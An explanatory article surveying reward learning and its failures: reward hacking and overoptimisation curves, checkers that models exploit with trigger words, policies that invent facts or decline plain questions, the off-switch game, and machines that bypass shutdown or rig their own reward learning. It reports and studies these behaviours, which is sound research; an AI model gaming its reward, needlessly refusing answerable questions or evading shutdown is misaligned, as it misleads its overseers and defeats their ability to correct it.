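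Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards, starting from the same earlier model as the original. GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the original model's between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean it favoured neither. In a separate comparison, DPO treated the original model's responses as preferred and reproduced its behaviour slightly better, with 49.6% against 48.1%. Beigi and colleagues accept this because they want a separate reward that people can analyse.

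These results show that the method can recover much of a known reward. Checking against a known reward is a stronger test than most IRL experiments on people allow, but retraining from the same starting point can't reveal errors that matter only in new conditions, as in the example of the door that sticks. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy, and they claim only to explain the change in behaviour.

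Recovering a reward also doesn't prove that anyone optimised it, as with the demonstrator who rolls a die. If someone fine-tuned a model on Shakespeare, the method would return a reward for Shakespearean wording, even though the training used no reward model.

Beigi and colleagues then split the recovered reward into simpler features to find those that reward padding or needless refusals. They need roughly 100 to 500 examples of responses that scored well for the wrong reasons to identify the features at fault. They list this as a limitation, because someone must already know what a bad high-scoring response looks like.

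## What goes wrong when a fixed reward is optimised?

A fixed reward defines success for the algorithm that optimises it. Behaviour that earns more reward than it should therefore counts as a good solution, and the harder the algorithm searches, the more likely it is to find such behaviour.

Reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while performance on the real task falls, can happen wherever the reward comes from. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each gram of dust it picks up, the robot can get more reward by emptying its bag on the floor and picking the dust up again. If a checker tests a sorting program on only three lists, a program that has stored the three answers gets the maximum reward. A reward model trained on human ratings reproduces the raters' mistakes.

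Some errors in a reward are harmless. If the reward is too high by the same amount everywhere, every ranking stays the same (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). But it is hard to guarantee that a reward is safe under any amount of optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that if raising one reward never lowers another, the two must rank all policies identically, except in trivial cases.

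### What freezing the reward removes

While maximum-entropy IRL runs, its updates keep correcting the reward if it overrates an action. Freezing the reward stops this correction. The saddle-point guarantee that optimising the reward recovers the demonstrator's policy then holds only for the forward problem the reward was fitted to, with the same transition probabilities and entropy weight.

Behaviour can change with the strength of optimisation, as well as with the transitions, as in the stuck door example. Suppose the 80/20 demonstrator cooks meat 80% of the time and fish 20%. Optimising the fitted reward with an entropy weight of 1 reproduces these proportions, but with a weight of 0.1 the policy cooks meat practically 100% of the time. The kind of penalty matters too. If we replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of weight 1 for leaving a reference policy that cooks meat 95% of the time,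 the same reward produces a policy that cooks meat 98.7% of the time.

Skalse and Abate point out that imitating the household under the original conditions doesn't require knowing its real preferences. That knowledge becomes necessary when the reward is given to a stronger optimiser.

### One response in a thousand

Suppose a language model can give 1,000 responses to a prompt, all equally likely before training. A reward model scores 999 of them correctly, and the best of these is worth 1. The remaining response never appeared in the training data. It is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 2.

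The average error over all 1,000 responses is 2/1,000 = 0.002, and the error on the responses in the data is zero. Yet an algorithm that maximises the score picks the bad response every time and gets a true reward of 0 when it could have had 1. Collecting more data at random is a slow way to find the error, since 1,000 random draws miss the bad response 37% of the time.

We can turn this into a general bound. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on response y, π* the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the learned one. The learned reward puts π̂ at least level with π*. So π̂ can be truly worse only as far as the learned reward underrates π* or overrates π̂:

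value of π* − value of π̂ ≤ Σ π*(y) e(y) + Σ π̂(y) e(y)

Developers can't measure these sums in advance, because their tests measure the error under the distribution of the data, μ(y). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality links the two. For any policy π,

Σ π(y) e(y) ≤ √[ Σ π(y)² / μ(y) ] × √[ Σ μ(y) e(y)² ]

The first factor measures coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the policy's responses. It equals 1 if the policy behaves exactly like the data and grows as the policy moves to responses that are rare in the data. The second factor is the typical error on data like the training data. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) also uses the first factor to bound its own measure of coverage.

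If the data are uniform random draws, the policy that always gives the bad response has a coverage factor of √1,000 = 31.6. The typical error is √0.004 = 0.063. Their product is 2, which is exactly how much the reward model overrates this policy. If the response could never appear in the data, μ(y) is zero and the bound is infinite.

Developers of language models usually optimise more gently than this, with a KL penalty. Suppose that 500 of the correctly scored responses are worth 1 and the other 499 are worth 0, and that all 1,000 are equally likely under the reference policy. The formula for the optimal policy then gives:

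| Penalty weight | Probability of the bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.736 | 0.729 |
| 0.3 | 5.1% | 1.019 | 0.916 |
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 1.223 | 0.767 |
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 1.978 | 0.022 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, but the true reward rises at first and then collapses. A developer who saw only the third column would think training was going well.

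Longer tasks can show the same pattern. Aouad and colleagues cite a geometric explanation by Karwowski and colleagues (2024). The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces. If the learned and true rewards point in roughly the same direction, optimising the learned reward raises both while the policy is in the interior. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along it, and raising the learned reward further may then lower the true one.

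### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

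They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and any further optimisation does harm. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

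Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. One is noise. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy is real. This noise can't make the gold score fall, however. They attribute the fall mainly to errors that grow outside the training data. For example, longer answers might be better over the range that raters saw but worse beyond it.

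The gold model is a convenient substitute for people, but it does not reproduce the mistakes people make when they compare responses, so the curves show only part of the problem. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

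Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, in which the largest achievable gain grows in proportion to

√( the smaller of ln M and K )

for M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K. They get this from a simple selection problem. The best of n independent, normally distributed scores is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. If K is much larger than ln M, the policy has room to move but no data to tell it where to go.

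Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. With noiseless labels, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although a curve in ln M fit about as well for the smallest proxy. The law is rather discouraging in practice, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. However, they selected or reweighted existing samples and did not train a policy, so the law still needs testing under reinforcement learning.

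### Reward models and rubrics in 2026

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies using models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, with two larger reward models as the gold standard. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward did not appear in the gold reward, depending on which models they paired. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, and they attribute this to the KL penalty.

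The policies' behaviour depended on what each proxy overrated. One proxy overrated confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Most of this behaviour was present before reinforcement learning, when the same models invented facts in 83% and 95% of cases. The other proxy overrated displays of diligence, and its effect was much larger. The two models trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead.

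Both proxies also failed to penalise answers that went along with a user's wrong suggestion. But they didn't score such answers higher either, and the answers did not become more common with optimisation. This fits the argument about harmless errors, since giving more of these answers would not have raised the proxy score.

For tasks without a single right answer, developers increasingly base the reward on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model checks one by one. These rewards fail in a similar way. In the medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong model as checkers. With the weak checker, the score on an outside health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost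 a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong checker it was still rising at the end of training.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Programs that check answers automatically can also give wrong rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors and concluded that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can trigger the errors deliberately.

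Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability p and rejects correct ones with probability q, at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns p. If both error rates are 40%, a correct answer earns 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, so learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with no rewards reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

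An error in the checker is far more dangerous when the model can trigger it by what it writes. In experiments described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues rigged a checker for arithmetic tasks so that it could approve wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Another rigged error worked only half the time, and the model never came to rely on it. In a different study, the checker was a language model that tended to approve answers with a thoughtful-sounding opening. Eventually 94% of the outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

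Developers have also run into this problem by accident. The *Gaia2* (2026) project, which tests AI agents on simulated everyday tasks, used its own checker as a training reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its tool calls, which led the language model inside the checker to approve them by mistake. Adding a style check stopped this behaviour.

Models can exploit a reward even when it requires a mathematical proof. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications, which a program could satisfy without doing what the task intended. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs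 using the verifier's feedback. On the remaining tasks, where the gain is more credible, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Researchers disagree about where hacking comes from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts the view that models inherit it from earlier training with the view that reinforcement learning actively amplifies it. The studies in Gupta and Joshi's review offer some support for both. After training on examples of which 1.2% contained hacking, two of six models were hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of eight models learned to hack without that earlier training. These samples are small, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so it isn't clear how far the results generalise.

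### Staying close to the reference policy

In the 1,000-response example, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.3 works well, but a weight of 0.1 is disastrous. A developer needs the true reward to know which weight works.

Experiments differ on how much effect the penalty has. Gao and colleagues found that it only acted as early stopping, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. Wang and colleagues found almost no decline from the peak at penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.05, and a small decline of 0.067 standard deviations at 0.001.

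A small divergence doesn't prove safety either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 test items fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the reported KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that divergence were measured over whole responses to the same prompts, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 percentage points between the two steps, not 17. The reported figure may be an average per token, which adds up over a long answer, or 84 items may be too few for a reliable measurement. On a larger set of 320 examples, the fully trained model had lost 43 points.

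### Scoring cautiously

Zhao and colleagues lowered their reward estimates for rarely observed actions. If this keeps the learned reward from ever exceeding the true one, the second sum in the bound drops out, and the loss depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as moving from requiring coverage of every policy to requiring coverage of only one. In the example, a pessimistic reward model would give the unseen response a low score, so the optimiser would pick a good response from the data.

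*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind without any KL penalty, provided that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one. But pessimism about rare responses can't correct the raters' mistakes. If raters often saw a bad response and liked it, the data will strongly support the high score that the reward model gives it.

An approximation that takes little compute is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. This works if the models make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but in Wang and colleagues' test an ensemble did worse than a single proxy reward model. With two proxies from different model families combined, the trained policy beat its starting point in 61.4% of comparisons, against 66.6% with one proxy. Penalising long answers also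 lowered the win rate, to 60.4%.

More training data alone helped. When the best of 64 responses was picked, the share of the gain in proxy reward that was not matched by a gain in gold reward fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000.

### Letting the reward move again

Developers can also collect new judgements of the current policy's responses and refit the reward, which can correct errors that a frozen reward would keep. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the policy gives the bad response 98% of the time, so the first rater to check its output will almost certainly see it. The next reward model can then score that response correctly if the rater recognises that it is bad.

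Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to four would help as much as going from four to sixteen. They assumed that a and b stay the same from round to round and did not test the prediction. Wang and colleagues cite Wolf and colleagues (2025), who later found diminishing gains from repeated rounds.

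A developer can instead correct the reward during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random share of responses, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. Checking 20% of responses with a small penalty raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%, while checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%. The rare, large penalties made training erratic because a few responses dominated each update.

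Beigi and colleagues apply a similar correction to a model that has already learned to hack. After recovering its reward and identifying the suspicious features, they retrain it with a penalty on those features. In one version, the penalty's weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the features contribute more than a set limit and falls when they contribute less. They report that their repairs substantially reduced hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of the original.

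How often the reward is corrected also matters. Egashira and colleagues tried switching from their rigged checker to a correct one at regular intervals. When they used the correct checker every ten steps, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. They had to use it every second step to prevent a complete collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

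## What changes if the system stays uncertain about the reward?

Suppose a machine has watched someone at breakfast and estimates that they want tea with probability 60% and coffee with probability 40%. Serving the right drink gives a reward of 1, and serving the wrong one gives 0. One design fixes the more probable reward function and serves tea, which gives 0.6 on average. Another design keeps both reward functions and treats whatever the person does next as more evidence. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, this machine asks, serves the drink the person names and gets 0.9. The first machine never asks, because under its fixed reward function tea is certain to be right and asking would only reduce its reward.

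Staying uncertain makes a difference only if more evidence can arrive. A machine that can neither ask the person nor watch them does best by maximising the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and this average is itself a fixed reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a machine that acts alone after a learning phase. The paper is mainly about machines that keep learning while acting in the same world as the person.

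### The assistance game

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models this case as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The game is a Markov decision process in which the next state depends on both the person's action a_H and the machine's action a_R. The reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both actions and θ, which stands for the person's preferences. Both players know how probable each combination of starting state and θ is.

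The game starts with a random draw of θ, which only the person ever sees. At each step, the person and the machine both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and then receive the same reward.

The machine's objective is therefore fixed from the beginning, and only its estimate of θ changes. Taken literally, IRL would have a robot adopt the reward it infers. A robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning might then try to drink coffee itself, which nobody wants. In an assistance game, the robot instead earns reward when the person gets coffee.

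### From two players to one

Planning for two players with different information is extremely hard in general. The assistance game is easier because the players differ in only one piece of information, θ. The game can be treated as the problem of an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, which excludes θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the machine what to do and gives the person a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". The coordinator faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state, called a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state combines the world state s with θ, so 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ give 1,000 hidden states.

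Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can do as well as any pair of policies. An optimal policy therefore needs only the current state and the machine's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each θ, so the machine doesn't have to store the rest of the history.

The reduced problem is still large, because the coordinator chooses among rules instead of single actions. If the person has 5 actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) rules to consider at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also works for people who do not choose perfectly.

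Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that no real person will follow a coordinator's rules, so the optimal pair of policies is an ideal. Beyond the computational difficulty, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, how the machine should update its belief depends on the person's entire policy, because an action is evidence only when compared with what the person would have done under a different θ.

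### Why a person should teach

Classical IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts as if no machine were learning from them. But a demonstrator who knows about the learner can often do better by giving up a little reward to make their actions more informative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The machine watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples:

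| The person makes | Worth | The machine then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. The machine would then infer only that θ is below 0.5, estimate it as 0.25, the average over that range, and make 90 staples. By making one of each instead, the person loses 0.02 in reward but gains 4.1 from the machine's better choice. This works even if the machine treats the person as an ordinary expert, who would make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

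When θ is below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), while teaching by making one of each leads to 51. Teaching is therefore better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to 69.27, because most people in this example have preferences strong enough for the expert's choice to reveal what matters.

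The paper's experiment used a larger problem with simulated people. The simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the available time. The robot then started from a random cell and had to collect reward by itself. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known location. An expert demonstrator maximised reward during the demonstration. An instructive demonstrator chose the route that maximised

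reward of the route − η × (squared distance between the route's feature totals and the target totals)

The target totals are those the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and η sets the weight on teaching. In one illustrated case, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

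The robot used maximum-entropy IRL in both conditions. Over 500 random rewards in each, instructive demonstrations led to less lost reward and more accurate predicted behaviour and weights, for both numbers of features. They worked best when the robot modelled the demonstrator's behaviour as moderately noisy. A robot that models the behaviour as perfect can't distinguish between rewards with the same best route, and one that models it as random learns nothing.

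These results also complicate using ordinary IRL with people. If experienced users start to teach, as the paper expects, a learner that treats their detours as expert behaviour has the wrong model of what they are doing.

### A written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also something a person does, so a machine can treat the reward as evidence too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If w̃ is the written reward, w* the intended one and M the training environment, the likelihood is

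P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp( β × average true reward, under w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M )

A larger β means a more careful designer. Suppose a designer can write a reward that sends a robot around a lawn or one that sends it across. A designer who wants to protect the grass values these routes at 3 and 1, while one who cares only about speed values them at 2 and 3. At β = 1, the first kind writes the "around" reward 88% of the time and the second kind 27%. A robot that considered both kinds equally likely before receiving the "around" reward would then assign a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 77% to the designer wanting to protect the grass.

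Now suppose the training environment contains no lava. Every weight on lava produces the same behaviour there, so the weight the designer wrote provides no evidence about what they think of lava. Even if they wrote zero, the robot's belief about the true weight does not change.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires the behaviour that every alternative reward would have produced. One approximation solves the forward problem and then the inverse problem. The robot optimises the written reward in the training environment, then runs maximum-entropy IRL as if it had seen β expert demonstrations of the resulting behaviour.

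The robot also has to use its uncertainty when it plans. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the average is 0, so a robot that maximises average reward drives straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case over a sample of possible rewards. Taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for the whole route.

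They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava under four conditions:

| Condition | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The robot can identify lava, but the designer never thought about it | The written weight on lava is arbitrary |
| Two sensors agree in training but disagree about lava | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
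| The reward is fitted to 50 raw measurements of dirt, grass and targets | The fitted formula gives lava an arbitrary value |
| The reward is based on a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets | The classifier may label lava as a target |

A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into lava, and inverse reward design substantially reduced this. Both approaches did much worse in the classifier condition, where the robot reasoned about terrain only after the classifier had mislabeled it.

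Worst-case planning avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the intended one, and it assumes that designers make random errors instead of systematic ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the best use of the remaining uncertainty would be to ask the designer further questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops this idea with a system that proposes new environments to the designer, chosen to reveal as much as possible about the intended reward. The designer responds with a reward that works in the proposed environment.

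### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the reward can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide.

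Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows which case applies, but the machine does not.

Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0

Deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 15 = 4.8

The machine defers because the person's decision contains information. An accidental power cut would not help in the same way, because it would stop good actions as often as bad ones. In this example, each percentage point of human error lowers the value of deferring by 0.12, so deferring is better than acting unless the person is wrong at least half the time.

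Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with correct probabilities never loses by deferring to a person who judges perfectly, and strictly gains whenever the action might be either good or bad. But if the machine is certain the action is worth +10, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth only 9, so the machine bypasses the off switch.

### When the uncertainty fades

A machine that learns well will become more certain, and its incentive to defer will shrink. Continuing with the same payoffs:

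| Machine's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring to a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 4.80 |
| 90% | 7.50 | 9 | 7.95 |
| 95% | 8.75 | 9.50 | 8.48 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.90 | 8.90 |

Above about 93%, the machine does better by ignoring the fallible judge. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, a phrase that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) also cites. When the machine's belief follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the incentive to defer:

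σ² × (how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

The first term is the benefit of an informed decision and vanishes as σ shrinks. The second is what the machine would lose if the person decided at random.

One reply is that a well-informed machine should sometimes refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't obey if the toddler presses a big red button. In the table, too, the person is better off on average when the machine acts at 95% confidence, as long as that confidence is accurate. But if the machine can refuse when it is confident, the off switch is useless when that confidence is unjustified, which is when it is most needed.

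A designer could make the machine less certain than the evidence warrants. In the paper's calculations, this strengthened the machine's incentive to defer, but the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The model assumes that the off switch is the machine's only source of information about the reward. If it had other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

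### When the machine starts from the wrong assumptions

Suppose the machine puts the probability that an action is good at 99% when the correct probability is 60%. It then acts at once and earns an average of 0, although deferring to the fallible judge would have earned 4.8. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines errors of this kind, in which the machine remains uncertain about the person's preferences but the possibilities it considers don't include the true ones.

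In Carey's game, a person gives orders and the machine decides whether to follow them. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. The machine has the right probabilities for θ, but there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes it calculate 2 + 52θ instead. With that error, the machine chooses the risky action at both values of θ, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of games, the error coincides with θ = 1 and the payoff is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person's average payoff is negative whatever they do.

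Carey then tries several ways to repair the design:

| Design | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|
| The machine can shut down but decides for itself whether to obey | Negative |
| The code forces it to obey a shutdown order | 0.9 |
| The same, but the machine can avoid situations where the order works | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0, because it always shuts down |
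| The same, with compensation for shutting down; avoiding the order costs a little | Positive |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down; avoiding the order earns a little | Negative |

In the second row, the person orders the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is faulty. The person does much better by using a simple rule than by relying on the machine's uncertainty, as long as the machine can't get around the rule.

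This is consistent with the off-switch theorems, because they assume that the machine's beliefs are correct. The disagreement is about how much to rely on that assumption. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button precisely when other precautions have failed, so it should depend on one small, verified part of the system instead of the whole reward model. A possible defence, proposed by Milli and colleagues and discussed by Carey, is to test the model by having the machine first follow orders for a fixed number of steps and check whether its model predicts them. This can catch some errors, but an undetected error can still make the machine ignore shutdown orders.

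*The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the objection further, pointing out that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one. If people's preferences don't form a single reward function, every value of θ is wrong.

### When the machine can influence what it learns

A machine that learns its reward while it acts can affect its own evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as their reward function. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 for either career, the child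 asks her and gets 9 instead of 1. If the career were already fixed, asking her would be the worse choice, whichever career it was.

Armstrong and colleagues define two protections. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function that it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the learned reward depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still exploit an unriggable one. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards but not the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The program will still make the swap, because it will then be rewarded when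 its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is easier than winning.

An experiment tested these ideas on a small grid, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south representing two careers. The father was one step away and the mother two, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The standard agent learned its reward from whichever parent it asked first, and gave both careers equal weight until then. The other agent used the correct reward, defined as the answer the mother would have given if the agent had gone straight to her.

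| What the agents know about the parents | Standard agent's own estimate of its reward | Standard agent's correct reward | Other agent's correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the answer is unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

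In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it already has. In the second, it avoids asking because an honest answer would replace its half-weighted reward for the money with a reward for the stethoscope. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

The second agent's rule is a general remedy. Armstrong and colleagues compare it with telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can write in the real envelope, but that doesn't change what that person would have written. The remedy requires designers to define in advance what counts as asking and answering. Armstrong and colleagues add that any process people can modify while the system is running is almost certainly riggable, so the remedy makes it harder to keep the option of correcting the system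 later.

In theory, an assistance game meets the stricter definition, because θ is set at random at the start and the machine only learns about it. Whether it does in practice depends on the behavioural model. Suppose a leading question makes 90% of people say "tea". If the model accounts for this, that answer is weak evidence. But if the model treats every answer as sincere, asking the question will make the machine confident that the person wants tea. By its own calculation, the machine has nothing to gain from the leading question, but it also has no reason to avoid it.

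### Building houses with an unknown plan

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with around ten possible rewards. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in an environment based on Minecraft. A person has the plan of a house, and an assistant helps to build it without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with over 20,000 possible actions and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Correctly placing or removing a block adds 1 to the reward and each mistake subtracts 1, whether the person or the assistant does it.

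PPO, the usual algorithm for the forward stage of RLHF, failed at this task. Most of an untrained assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant might then stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by simulating many possible continuations before each move. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and makes four predictions: which action to take, how much reward will follow, what the person will do next and which type of block belongs in each position. The search uses the last two to simulate the person's response and average the reward over possible houses. With the same simulated person, the results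 were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage came from what it had learned, not from extra computation during the test.

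The behavioural model here is the simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of it with recordings of five people building houses. A model trained by reinforcement learning to be approximately Boltzmann-rational predicted people's actions badly and finished 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. A model that copied the recordings predicted actions well but finished only 41%, because its small mistakes accumulated. A model that combined copying with search predicted actions almost as well and finished 75%, so they used it to train the final assistant.

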